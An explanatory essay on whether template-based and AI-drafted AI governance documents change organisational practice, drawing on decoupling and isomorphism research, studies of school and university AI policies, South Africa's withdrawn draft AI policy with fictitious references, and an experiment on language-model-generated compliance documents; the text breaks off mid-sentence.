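# AI-written and template-based AI governance: do the documents change practice?

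## Governance documents and the gap between policy and practice

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks through which an organisation controls the AI systems that it builds or uses. Much of it takes written form. A governance document is any text in which an organisation sets out how it controls its AI. The main kinds are these:

- A policy is a set of internal rules on which AI tools staff may use, for what work, and with whose approval.
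- An impact assessment is a written analysis of the harms that a system may cause, made before or during its use; EU data protection law requires one version, the data protection impact assessment or DPIA.
- A model card is a short standard document on an AI model's uses, tests and limits.
- An audit report is an inspector's account of what he or she checked and found.
- A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

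Many organisations base their governance documents on a template, a ready-made text or form that many others also fill in or adapt. The resulting documents contain boilerplate, wording copied from one document to the next with little or no change.

A hypothetical software company of forty people sells a scheduling tool to hospitals. One hospital sends a questionnaire that asks, among other things, whether the company has a formal AI policy. It doesn't, so a manager finds a template, adds the company's name, gets the director's signature and answers yes. The hospital files the answer. Such requests are common enough that ready-made lists of them exist. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, in which one item has the auditor establish that "there is a formal policy or playbook for corrective action". According to an opinion article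 in Computer Weekly, buyers in tenders also increasingly ask about past AI incidents and near misses, questions that a template is less useful for answering.

If this company used the same template as other suppliers, its policy is almost certainly similar to theirs, and anyone with copies of the documents can check. But the text doesn't show whether the company's programmers follow the policy, so somebody has to look at their work to find out. Perhaps they had already been reviewing AI-written code for a year and the template only put their habit on paper, or perhaps nobody has opened the file since the director signed it.

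Since the 1970s, sociologists of organisations have studied how organisations facing the same pressures come to resemble one another, a process they call institutional isomorphism. They have also studied the gap between an organisation's documents and its work, which they call decoupling.

### Why an organisation might adopt a rule and not use it

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, started from field research that repeatedly found that staff broke rules, managers did not carry out decisions, and inspection was too vague to coordinate much. These findings conflicted with the theory of the time, which held that organisations have departments, job descriptions and written procedures because these coordinate the work. Meyer and Rowan reasoned that something else must explain why organisations have so much formal structure.

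Their explanation distinguishes formal structure (the blueprint of offices, programmes, goals and policies) from what people do day to day. They argue that the blueprint comes largely from outside the organisation. Any modern society has accepted ideas about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department, a safety programme or a research unit. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas rationalised myths. They are rationalised because they turn a social purpose into a technical matter with a prescribed means, and they are myths because people take them for granted, regardless of evidence about results. A myth in this sense need not be false. Because the parts are ready-made, "it takes only a little entrepreneurial energy to assemble them into a structure". Meyer and Rowan were writing about departments and programmes, but the description also fits a downloaded AI policy.

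In return, the organisation gains legitimacy. Outsiders regard it as properly run, so they lend to it, fund it, buy from it and don't sue it. Meyer and Rowan give the everyday example of a No Smoking sign. A building needs one whether or not anybody enforces it, because without it the owner could be accused of negligence and, at the extreme, the state may close the building. An econometric forecast can help in a similar way even if no one in the firm reads or believes it. Investors find it reassuring beforehand, and if the plan fails, the managers can use it to show that they decided prudently. The AI policy in the example brings this kind of benefit on the day it is signed, because the company stays on the hospital's list of suppliers.

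General rules can be hard to apply to particular cases. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a given class. A template clause requiring human review of every AI output makes sense for a letter to a patient but very little sense for a tool that suggests lines of code all day. Rules from different sources may also contradict one another. The organisation could refuse the rule, conform rigidly and cut off outside relationships, admit openly that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform. Meyer and Rowan think each of these responses would lose it support or legitimacy.

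The organisation therefore keeps its formal structure but lets its work diverge from it, which is called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and do not supervise them closely. Goals become vague, and data on results become scarce (hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, "treat, not cure, patients"). People solve practical problems informally, sometimes by breaking the rules. As a result, organisations in the same industry will tend to look alike on paper but may differ widely in practice, which matters a good deal for AI policies.

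Meyer and Rowan argue that an organisation that does not check its own work is held together by a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly and protects that assumption by not looking too closely. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government offices also accept credentials at face value, because an inspection would signal distrust and might uncover problems that damage both sides. The hospital that files the "yes" without a further question is behaving as the theory predicts, and it may not have wanted more than the "yes". Theorists of decoupling usually assume that whoever demands a practice means the demand literally, but *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) disputes this.

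Some later scholars come close to treating decoupling as fraud. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of four decades of this research, describe it as a "conscious disconnect" and say that organisations which practise it must avoid close inspection or be exposed as frauds. Meyer and Rowan themselves took a milder view. They held that the confidence ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent", because people who have publicly committed themselves to the structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. The evidence favours leaving motive open. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where no one coordinated the firm's response, the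 gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes arose without intent.

Meyer and Rowan's article sets out an argument, with six propositions and some suggestions for testing them, but contains no data of its own. They also state a limit to the argument. Organisations range from producers whose output customers can judge, which have to keep their work in line with their formal structure, to organisations such as schools, whose output is hard to appraise. Customers and governments can inspect and condemn a car more easily than they can discredit a high school graduate. An AI product seems to sit somewhere between. The hospital will notice within a week if the scheduling tool double-books its operating theatres, but it will not notice the supplier's staff pasting patient records into a chatbot, which is the sort of conduct that an AI policy is supposed to govern.

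Some practitioners already report a gap between policy and practice. In *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure*, a note for the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Mushahwar and Wagner (2026) write that most organisations would struggle to explain how a given AI system produced a decision, and that they lack reliable evidence, not policies. This is the two lawyers' impression from a trade fair, and they give no count of organisations to support it.

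### Why the documents come to look alike

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organisation takes its structure from outside. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why so many organisations end up with the same structure. They argue that the state and the professions have replaced market competition as the main force behind bureaucracy. Once organisations form a recognisable field, dealing with and watching one another, their managers "make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them". Three kinds of pressure produce this result.

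Coercive pressure comes from whoever has power over the organisation. That power can be legal, as when a law requires a DPIA, but it need not be. Boxenbaum and Jonsson's examples include grant-makers that insist on a particular accounting practice and buyers that accept only suppliers certified as conforming to an international (ISO) standard. The hospital's questionnaire is a similar case, since no law requires the software company to have an AI policy, but the company needs the contract.

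Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who do not know what a good AI policy looks like copy one from a company they consider successful. Personal ties can also influence which company they copy. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study by Still and Strang, who followed an elite bank's benchmarking efforts and found that it imitated highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had hired executives.

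Normative pressure comes mainly from the professions. Privacy lawyers and security officers who took the same courses bring the same idea of a responsible policy to each employer, and would feel negligent if the employer didn't have one.

In practice the pressures mix. The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to adopt a recognised framework "rather than inventing everything from scratch", and suggests its own AI Controls Matrix or Google's Secure AI Framework. That pressure is normative because it comes from professional advice, but part of the appeal is surely Google's standing, which makes it mimetic too. Outsiders also can't easily tell which pressure an organisation responded to. The organisation theorists Scott and Davis list signs of each: laws and sanctions for coercive pressure, certification and accreditation for normative, and common beliefs for mimetic. Yet an organisation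 may hold a certificate because its security officer believed in it or because its largest customer demanded it.

According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, few studies have tested the prediction that organisations in a field become more alike. Most assume it and trace how some practice spread. The few that measured similarity disagree, partly because they measured different things. American schools were more alike at the higher levels of administration than at levels nearer the classroom. Kraatz and Zajac found that the programmes American colleges offered became less alike over time. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found a high degree of isomorphism among UK public organisations when they measured compliance with outside pressure, and a much lower one when they measured convergence on a common practice. Beckert (2010) objects more generally that the emphasis on convergence is one-sided and leaves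 out how organisations diverge.

Two AI policies with the same headings may make different commitments, and even policies with the same commitments may allow different exceptions. Anyone who claims that governance documents are "all the same" should therefore say what they compared.

### Following a policy and missing its purpose

A policy can be ineffective even when there is no gap between policy and practice. Suppose the software company follows its policy, so a human reviewer clicks "approve" on every AI output and a log records the click. The reviewers, however, have eight seconds for each item and catch almost nothing.

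Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, separated these two failures. In policy–practice decoupling, the gap most people have in mind, an organisation has a rule and does not act on it. Adopting the visible forms of compliance in this way, without changing conduct, is called ceremonial or symbolic compliance. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the policy, but it does not achieve its purpose, or no one can tell whether it does. Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling is now more prevalent and more consequential, because pressure for accountability and transparency makes it harder to ignore a policy outright. Where the link between means and ends is obscure, they expect internal structures to grow more complex, reform to continue without end, and resources to be diverted from the organisation's core goals.

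A companion study, *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012), quantifies the distinction using interviews with the leaders of 200 charities, randomly sampled from the San Francisco Bay Area, about their use of business methods. Ninety-three of the charities had a strategic plan or were writing their first, and 80 of their leaders discussed planning in enough detail for the researchers to classify the answers. In 24 cases the plan changed nothing. One director called the plan a "doorstop", and others could not find theirs. In 49 cases planning had become part of the charity's ordinary work.

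Directors of 71 of the 80 charities mentioned a pressing short-term need, often a funder's demand, as a reason for having a plan. Such needs were about equally common among charities with an idle plan (21 of 24) and those with a plan in use (44 of 49). An organisation may therefore write a document because an outsider wants it and then go on to use it. When a policy that was only symbolic comes to govern practice, researchers call the change recoupling.

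The findings call for caution because the study relies on what directors said about their own organisations, and the coders agreed on whether a plan was in use only 74% of the time. Most of the charities were small, and the study did not concern AI. Bromley and colleagues also count the 49 working plans as cases of means–ends decoupling because nobody could show whether planning advanced the charity's mission. A stricter definition, requiring proof that planning did not advance the mission, would yield fewer cases.

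Narrowing one of the two gaps may widen the other. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, considers fields where outsiders have trouble seeing what organisations do, tracing effects to causes and measuring results. Designers of standards in these fields worry about cheating, so they write concrete and uniform rules, attach strong incentives and spread "best practices". These measures improve compliance, but rigid rules suit complicated and varied situations badly and leave the people who apply them little room for judgement, so the standard may end up further from achieving its goal. Wijen's argument is conceptual and uses voluntary environmental and social standards as its illustration. He notes that research on what those standards achieve is inconclusive, with some studies reporting benefits and others reporting little, no or negative effect.

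AI governance seems to fit Wijen's description of an opaque field fairly well. A rule that every supplier must run one named fairness test is easy to check, but it may miss how a scheduling tool disadvantages patients at a particular hospital. Wijen proposes designing the main rules with the whole system in mind, getting adopters to take on the goal as their own, and allowing special rules for special settings, which would make the documents less alike. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly calls on corporate responsibility researchers to shift from studying whether companies carry out their activities to studying how those activities affect society and the environment.

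### Likeness is not evidence of neglect

Uniform documents are not a reliable sign of decoupling, even though documents are easier to compare than conduct is to observe. Examples are easy to find of both uniform and distinctive policies being followed, and of both being ignored. Theory gives some reason to expect a link, because the pressures that make organisations adopt the same rule also lead them to adopt it for show. But Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to how isomorphism and decoupling relate.

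| | People follow the document | People do not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The documents are alike | Aviation checklists: crews on the same type of aircraft work through much the same list before each flight | No Smoking signs in a building where nobody enforces them, an example from Meyer and Rowan |
| The documents are different | A job-training charity in the study by Bromley and colleagues wrote a plan around its own mission and came out of the process with a new name and identity | An infertility support group in the same study made ambitious plans and then found that it could not afford the staff |

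Placing the two charities in the bottom row is a judgement based on how their directors described the plans, since Bromley and colleagues did not compare the wording. Still, the support group shows that writing an original plan does not guarantee its use. Its leader recalled the decisions as "just fantasies", although the group had put a lot of time and thought into them.

Standardization can be useful, as it is in pilots' checklists. A crew can change aircraft or colleagues and still know what comes next, and departures from the list are easy to spot. If an AI policy is identical to a thousand others, the companies may have chosen the template because it was good, or because they wanted to satisfy a customer with the least effort. Only evidence of how the policy is used can show which, such as whether anyone has ever refused permission for an AI tool under it.

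The absence of a policy is also hard to interpret. Desai's *Decoupling in a Different Way* (2026) examined community policing in a panel of US law enforcement agencies and found support for the idea that organisations sometimes adopt a visible practice while avoiding the formal policy that would back it up. Without the policy, outsiders expect less, and the agency is freer to drop the practice later. A company with no AI policy might likewise be careful in its daily work but reluctant to commit itself in writing.

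Some rules leave each organisation to decide whether they apply to it, which makes a missing document harder to interpret. A company that publishes no assessment may have ignored the rule, or it may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the rule does not cover its system. In such cases, known as null compliance, the missing document alone does not show whether the company broke the rule.

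## How templates spread the same rules to many organisations

A clause in a school district's AI policy may come from a state template that draws on federal guidance. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind. Alabama's education department later referred to the framework in a template policy for the state's school districts. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of official AI guidance for schools, quotes a clause from the template. The clause commits the district to keep a register of AI systems that do not comply with the NIST framework or with the law, and to record who is responsible for reducing the risks. The template has the words "replace with the name of LEA" (local education agency) where the district's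 name belongs. A district that fills in its name then has a policy that refers to a federal framework its staff may never have read.

The rule's meaning changed slightly as it spread. NIST's framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark, so it isn't obvious what would make an AI system non-compliant with it. The district has to work that out itself or leave the register empty.

Commercial suppliers work from the same few originals, including the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. James Kavanagh, who trains AI governance staff, sells a course that comes with five document templates for buyers to adapt and "deploy immediately". Yet in the newsletter that advertises the course, *Templates and tutorials for your AI Governance Policy* (2026), Kavanagh also warns that most AI policies fail before anyone finishes them. After reviewing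 more than 100 policies, Kavanagh concluded that organisations try to do three jobs with one document: strategic direction for the board, risk management for developers, and practical advice for an employee who wants to use ChatGPT for marketing copy. Kavanagh also advises against turning a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 directly into a policy. These claims draw on the experience of someone who sells templates, and Kavanagh gives no counts, but it is plausible that a text written for every organisation needs some adapting before it suits one.

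Some designers want to supply rules that software can apply directly. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes "industry policy packs", which are ready-made rules for sectors such as healthcare or financial services, including who may do what and which actions need approval. A program inside the company's systems would evaluate these rules. A company that copied a pack would therefore copy the control as well as the wording, at least on systems connected to the program, whereas a company that downloads a text file still needs someone to act on it.

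### Codes of ethics after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Before AI, the best-measured case of copied governance documents was corporate codes of ethics. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002. Rules under the act require a listed company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior managers. FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley* explains that a company without a code must give its reasons. The stock exchanges went further and made a code covering employees, officers and directors a condition of listing, so a great many companies needed the same kind of document at about the same time. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these companies, said that "ethics codes do, and should, vary from company to company".

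Companies' codes of ethics varied less than the Commission had hoped. Notre Dame's *Code of Ethics Data* holds the codes that Forster, Loughran and McDonald compared for a 2009 article, which came from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They checked every sentence against those of the other firms, making more than 2.5 billion comparisons. On average, 36.8 sentences matched exactly, and in a few cases two firms' codes were practically identical. A typical code of the time ran to about 6,000 words, so most of its sentences were probably not word-for-word copies. But exact matching misses copied sentences in which even one word was changed.

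Holder-Webb and Cohen (2012) used plagiarism-detection software to study codes from 2004, soon after the rules took effect, in a sample of 75 US firms from five industries. They found that content and language had converged, and that much of the wording weakened the codes. One code, for example, did not specify which matters staff had to adhere to and which were negotiable. According to *Living up to your codes?*, a later study of codes and the cost of capital, Holder-Webb and Cohen also found that some firms had copied "off-the-shelf" codes from industry associations. Only one of the passages they reproduced to show this convergence was original, and it concerned Enron.

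Holder-Webb and Cohen found an exception in the sections on financial reporting, which also contained legal boilerplate but gave concrete guidance in emphatic language. They took this to mean that companies saw the scandals as a problem of fraudulent accounts and not of ethics in general. The exception also suggests that copying and vagueness are separate faults, because a passage of largely standard wording can still make clear what an accountant must not do.

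There is less evidence of how the copying happened. One person told Holder-Webb and Cohen anonymously that when codes became mandatory, her chief executive's instruction was to find out what others were doing and "put something together that looks like that". This is a single anecdote, but it closely matches the mimetic pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described.

A reviewer of the article offered a more sympathetic explanation. In many companies the legal department oversees the code, and reusing standard wording is normal and acceptable among lawyers. Forster and colleagues partly agree. They accept that duplication is often necessary in legal statements, but think statements of a company's values should be more original. This distinction seems right. Insider-trading law is the same for every listed company, so each has little reason to describe it in new words. But a company that copies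 its values from a competitor has presumably not thought very hard about them.

Holder-Webb and Cohen replied that the role of lawyers did not change their conclusion that firms probably did not intend the codes to constrain behaviour. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they examined the finished texts and not how any company wrote or used its code. Whether codes of ethics affect conduct is a separate question, and studies disagree on it.

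Copied documents can change over time. Loughran, McDonald and Otteson used a second set of the Notre Dame data to compare the codes of the same 347 large firms in 2008 and 2019. The average length rose from 6,054 words to 7,821. Uses of the phrase "speak up" across all the codes rose from 48 to 766, and the later codes also used more words about human rights, corruption and the environment. AT&T's code, however, changed by only ten words in eleven years. By 2019 the codes ranged from 320 words at Starbucks to 37,100 at the investment firm T. Rowe Price. Many companies had evidently taken up the same new topics but gave them very different amounts of space.

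### Measuring likeness among AI policies

In AI governance, the clearest evidence of copying comes from American schools. TeachAI, which the non-profit Code.org helped to launch, publishes a toolkit of model guidance. Wyoming's education department used the template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Memon and colleagues compared TeachAI's text with 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. They found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly verbatim sentences. The phrases overlap, so one copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, and the total is modest for this much text.

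Beyond these passages, the states share topics more than wording. All but one of the 36 documents cover data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias, and 28 cite TeachAI. But two-thirds of the 328 sources that Memon and colleagues identified appear in only one state's document. States cited one another 61 times but adopted something specific from the other state in only eight of those cases.

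Memon and colleagues also tested whether guidance reflected a state's own population. States with many rural pupils, English learners or pupils with disabilities were no more likely than others to discuss those groups, but states with many Native American pupils were more likely to discuss tribal communities. With 36 documents, the test could detect only large differences, so the first result is weak evidence that states ignored local needs. Memon and colleagues suggest that state agencies rely on outside organisations because they lack time, money or technical expertise, and warn that this reliance could make guidance less specific to each place.

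Counts of shared phrases miss text that somebody has reworded. Many researchers therefore use cosine similarity. A language model first converts each document into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

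Here A · B means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow is 5 long, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, used this measure on American universities. They collected 130 university AI policies and found only eight business schools with a policy of their own. The similarity between a school's policy and its university's averaged 0.767 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.99. They consider the two policies different everywhere except Berkeley and Northwestern. The business schools wrote mostly about tools and teaching, while the universities concentrated on data security and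 procurement.

It is hard to know whether 0.767 is high. Manikonda and Outlaw give no baseline, such as the similarity between a business school's policy and an unrelated university's, and any two documents about students and chatbots will have a good deal in common. The score depends partly on the language model. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which applies the measure to AI legislation, cautions that such models can squeeze scores into a narrow range. Cosine similarity is also better at detecting a shared subject than a shared rule. "Students may use AI" and "students may not use AI" would probably get a high similarity score, although the rules are opposites.

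The eight scores compare schools with their own universities, so they don't show how alike the universities are. Manikonda and Outlaw found a simpler similarity in wording, with weak words such as "may" and "can" outnumbering strong ones such as "must" and "prohibited" in 95% of the 130 policies.

Agreement was much stronger on who decides what. *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (LaFrance, 2026) examined about 400 policies and web pages from 50 flagship public universities, one in each US state. All 50 left decisions about AI in coursework to the instructor, 44 supplied sample statements for the course syllabus, and 46 issued central guidance on data protection or approved tools. LaFrance considers the pattern consistent with institutional isomorphism, but LaFrance's account also supports another explanation. American professors have long controlled their courses, while administrators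 have controlled data and compliance, so the universities could have applied that division of labour to AI without copying one another.

The universities differed more in attitude. LaFrance classed 32 as balanced, 10 as keen to innovate and 8 as restrictive. When universities supplied sample syllabus statements, they typically offered several versions, from a ban on AI to permission to use it, so two instructors who use the same university template can set opposite rules.

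*Beyond Detection* (Díaz, Linio and colleagues, 2026) sorted 91 university policies, 75 of them American, and found no dominant model. The largest group, 29 universities, had set up their own framework, committee or similar body. Another 25 took no position and left the decision to instructors. About 18% allowed AI with acknowledgement, and 10 universities took a restrictive line.

Some of these results seem to conflict with LaFrance's. Díaz and colleagues found data protection or confidentiality in only 13 of 91 policies, while LaFrance found guidance on data or tools at 46 of 50 universities. LaFrance's category was broader and included lists of approved software. The difference in sources is probably more important. LaFrance searched each university's website and gathered about eight documents per campus, whereas Díaz and colleagues used an existing collection of policies. A university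 that covers privacy on its IT department's page and cheating in its academic policy will appear to neglect privacy if a researcher reads only the policy. Estimates of how similar organisations' rules are therefore depend heavily on how many of their documents the researchers read.

### The same student under twenty sets of rules

Another way to compare policies is to apply them to the same conduct. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal (2026) wrote 15 short cases about students using generative AI and assessed each under the public rules of 20 Australian universities, as they stood in July 2026. Of the 300 combinations of case and university, Poudyal classed 120 as clearly prohibited, 97 as potential breaches, 27 as permitted with conditions and 56 as having no answer that the documents could support. None was classed as clearly permitted, which meant permitted without conditions.

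The results for four of the cases show how much depended on the conduct. Each row adds up to the 20 universities.

| What the student did | Permitted with conditions | Potential breach | Clearly prohibited | No supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for an outline and disclosed it | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Used AI to rewrite the language and disclosed it | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Used AI to find sources, then checked them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
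| Used AI for an outline and disclosed it, although the assignment banned AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Five universities would allow a student to openly use AI to polish the language of an essay, on certain conditions, and five others would clearly prohibit it. Poudyal attributes much of this difference to the universities' default rules. Some prohibit AI unless a lecturer or the assignment permits it, while others permit some uses as long as the student acknowledges them.

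The choice of default matters most where the formal rules do not mention AI. At Curtin University and RMIT University, the binding policies did not address AI in any of the 15 cases. Curtin's guidance had a short rule that students need written permission, and only one case remained unanswered. RMIT's guidance referred students to their course requirements but gave no rule for courses that had none, and ten cases remained unanswered.

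These classifications are less firm than they look in the table. Poudyal coded the cases with help from an AI agent and personally reviewed 201 of the 300. A second person, working without AI, then independently coded 75 combinations and agreed with the first result in 43 (57.3%). Half of the 32 disagreements were over whether conduct was clearly prohibited or only a potential breach. Merging those two categories raises agreement to 59 of 75, about 79%. With the categories merged, the rules of 13 universities would still count against the student who had AI rewrite the language, while five would allow it with conditions. The broad split is therefore more reliable than the exact labels, although ten other disagreements were over whether a use was conditionally permitted or unclear.

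Poudyal's study shows how a feature shared by many policies can leave the practical rule undecided. Educators' discretion played a part in 204 of the 300 combinations, much as it did at every American university in LaFrance's sample. A sentence that refers students to their lecturer can appear in twenty policies and lead to twenty different rules, or to no rule if the lecturer has given no instructions. The study can't show directly that near-identical texts produced different answers, because it did not measure how similar the universities' wording was and it covers written rules, not what a misconduct panel would decide.

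### The case for templates

Without a template, a small organisation would often write a worse document or none. The forty-person software company that supplies hospitals probably has no lawyer, let alone one who knows how privacy law applies to a chatbot. Even state education departments, with far more resources, turned to outside organisations for help. Some then helped schools in turn. Ohio published a model policy that school districts can adopt, and Montana, Michigan and North Carolina provided scoring sheets for judging AI vendors. Rhode Island advised schools to write a maximum total price into their AI contracts, which a first-time buyer could easily overlook.

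A good template can also settle questions that longer guidance leaves open. All 20 universities agreed on only one of Poudyal's cases, in which the assignment itself banned AI. Poudyal recommends standard assignment templates that state clearly what AI use is allowed and require students to check claims, quotations and references. Such templates can still allow different rules for different courses. LaFrance's syllabus statements come in different versions for this reason, and an instructor who picks one has at least made a decision and told the students.

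As with pilots' checklists, a shared text makes departures easy to spot. A hospital comparing thirty suppliers' policies may also notice that one supplier has left "name of responsible person" blank, which probably means it has not appointed anyone. For these comparisons, the most useful template fixes what is common to all organisations, such as the legal requirements, and leaves space for what each organisation has to decide.

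The main drawback is that mistakes and omissions spread with the rest of the text, and the copies go out of date together. About a quarter of the policies that Díaz and colleagues examined mention ChatGPT by name, which will look dated wherever staff and students have moved to other products. A shared source should be easier to correct, because its publisher can fix the text once for everybody, but adopters still have to notice the change. Of the 36 documents that Memon and colleagues studied, 26 had no version history and fewer than half committed to regular review. A school district that based its policy on one of them may have no easy way to tell whether the text it copied is still the current version.

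## What happens when a language model drafts the rules

A manager who needs an AI policy can now ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write one that includes the company's name and products, instead of looking for a template. Where a template has a blank for the "name of responsible person", the model can fill in a plausible job title, even if nobody at the company holds that job.

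### How common AI drafting is

The clearest estimates concern press releases. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 from the United Nations, dating from January 2022 to September 2024. They estimate that by the end of that period language models had written or substantially modified about 24% of the text on Newswire and about 16% on PRNewswire, two services that distribute corporate releases. For the UN's country teams, the estimated share rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

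The method estimates a share for a whole body of text and does not try to decide whether AI wrote a particular document. Language models use some words more often than people do. If researchers know how common a word is in human writing (from before ChatGPT) and in AI writing, they can work out what mixture of the two would produce the frequency that they observe:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

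α is the share of AI text. If a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in new press releases, then α is 0.25, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The researchers use many words at once and look for the α that fits them best.

For corporate releases from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the method gave a share of 2–3%, when the true share should have been close to zero. That error is small next to 24%. The levelling-off that Liang and colleagues found from late 2023 is harder to interpret. Most of the organisations that wanted to use AI may already have been using it, or newer models may have written in a way that the method could no longer recognise, in which case the later figures are too low. Those figures are also more than two years old.

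The share for AI policies or impact assessments could be higher or lower than for press releases. The results for small companies' job advertisements seem relevant, though. The estimated share reached 10–15% for some roles at firms founded after 2015, and was typically below 5% at firms founded before 1980. If policies follow the same pattern, AI drafting is most common at young, small companies, which are also the least likely to have a lawyer read the result.

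A few legislators tried AI drafting early and openly. In January 2023 the Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold introduced a bill to regulate systems like ChatGPT. ChatGPT had helped draft the bill, and Finegold disclosed this in its title. In May 2023 members of Costa Rica's congress introduced an AI bill that ChatGPT had drafted. Both bills were proposals that other legislators could amend or reject, so they show that politicians were willing to use the tool but not how an AI-drafted law works once it is in force.

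### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026. Cabinet had approved it for public comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), and the public had until 10 June to respond. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that an organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems in the draft. The next day the news site News24 reported that at least six of the 67 references in the 86-page document were fictitious. According to the technology news site TechCentral, the fictitious references named real journals and authors who had never written the articles cited.

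Malatsi announced the withdrawal on 26 April, and ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the formal notice followed on 12 June. The department suspended two officials while it investigated.

At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department's leaders gave slightly inconsistent accounts. The director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the two officials had acknowledged that ChatGPT was used in editing the document, which nobody had disclosed at the time. Jordan-Dyani also traced the references to a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish as background material, but would not confirm that the fictitious ones had come from it. Malatsi, as quoted in TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026), spoke of undisclosed AI use "in the formulation of the policy", which suggests more than editing.

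The case shows that nobody checked the references properly. ITWeb reported that Malatsi admitted to the committee that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". The text had passed through drafting, internal review and Cabinet, and at each stage people apparently assumed that someone else had checked the references, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. Outsiders found the problem about two weeks after publication.

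Six false entries in a bibliography could come from a text that people wrote and ChatGPT then edited, or from one that ChatGPT largely wrote. The evidence does not prove that a machine wrote the substance of the policy, or that the department copied it from Chile. The Parliament of South Africa's (2026) hearing notice referred only to "allegations" that portions of the document contained AI-generated content. The Next Web pointed out that no one had publicly confirmed whether the other 61 references were genuine.

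False references are unusually easy to detect because anyone can look up a journal article. If the draft had contained a false statement about how a department approves its AI systems, a reader outside the government would have had no comparable way to check it.

The department objects to using AI without disclosing it and without verifying the sources, but does not treat the use of AI itself as misconduct. Malatsi appointed a panel of seven unpaid experts to review the new draft's evidence and references, while the department's own staff remain responsible for writing it. The first plan was to publish the new draft for comment in January 2027. By October, the target was to reach Cabinet by March 2027 and seek public comment only after that, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In late November, officials told members of parliament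 that they had no mandate to brief them on the redraft, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The problems with the bibliography will therefore have delayed the policy by at least about a year.

Other governments have received documents with the same fault. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies and attributed them to real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases from official or quasi-official documents. These cases were all caught, so they can't show how often official documents contain fake citations.

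### An experiment with 800 compliance documents

News reports show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five language models produce 800 documents of two kinds that EU law requires, then checked their contents.

One kind was a digital battery passport, a record of a battery's identity, materials and environmental footprint that other companies' software must be able to read. The experiment covered the part on material composition, for which a published standard lists the fields. The other kind was a DPIA. The law sets out in general terms what a DPIA must contain but leaves the format to each organisation.

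The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three small models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). Every model received the same data about an example battery, or the same description of an invented case of data processing. The researchers wrote four prompts for each of the two kinds of document, with different amounts of guidance, and ran each prompt 20 times on each model, which produced 800 documents.

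The battery passports looked nearly perfect. Of the ten required fields, almost every model included every one, every time, and the worst result was 98% for three fields about hazardous substances. Bücheler and colleagues then ran three technical checks on the 400 files:

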